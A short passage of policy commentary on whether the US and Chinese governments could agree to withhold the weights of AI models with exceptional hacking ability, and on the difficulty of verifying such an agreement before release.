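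The United States has already acted against similar hacking abilities by suspending Claude Fable 5, and China has done so in its draft export rules. An agreement between the two governments to withhold only the weights of models with exceptional hacking ability would leave most open models alone, so it might be easier to reach than a general one. Each side could test whatever the other published, but by then a violation would be irreversible. To prevent violations, both governments would have to let outsiders test their strongest models before release, and neither has offered to.
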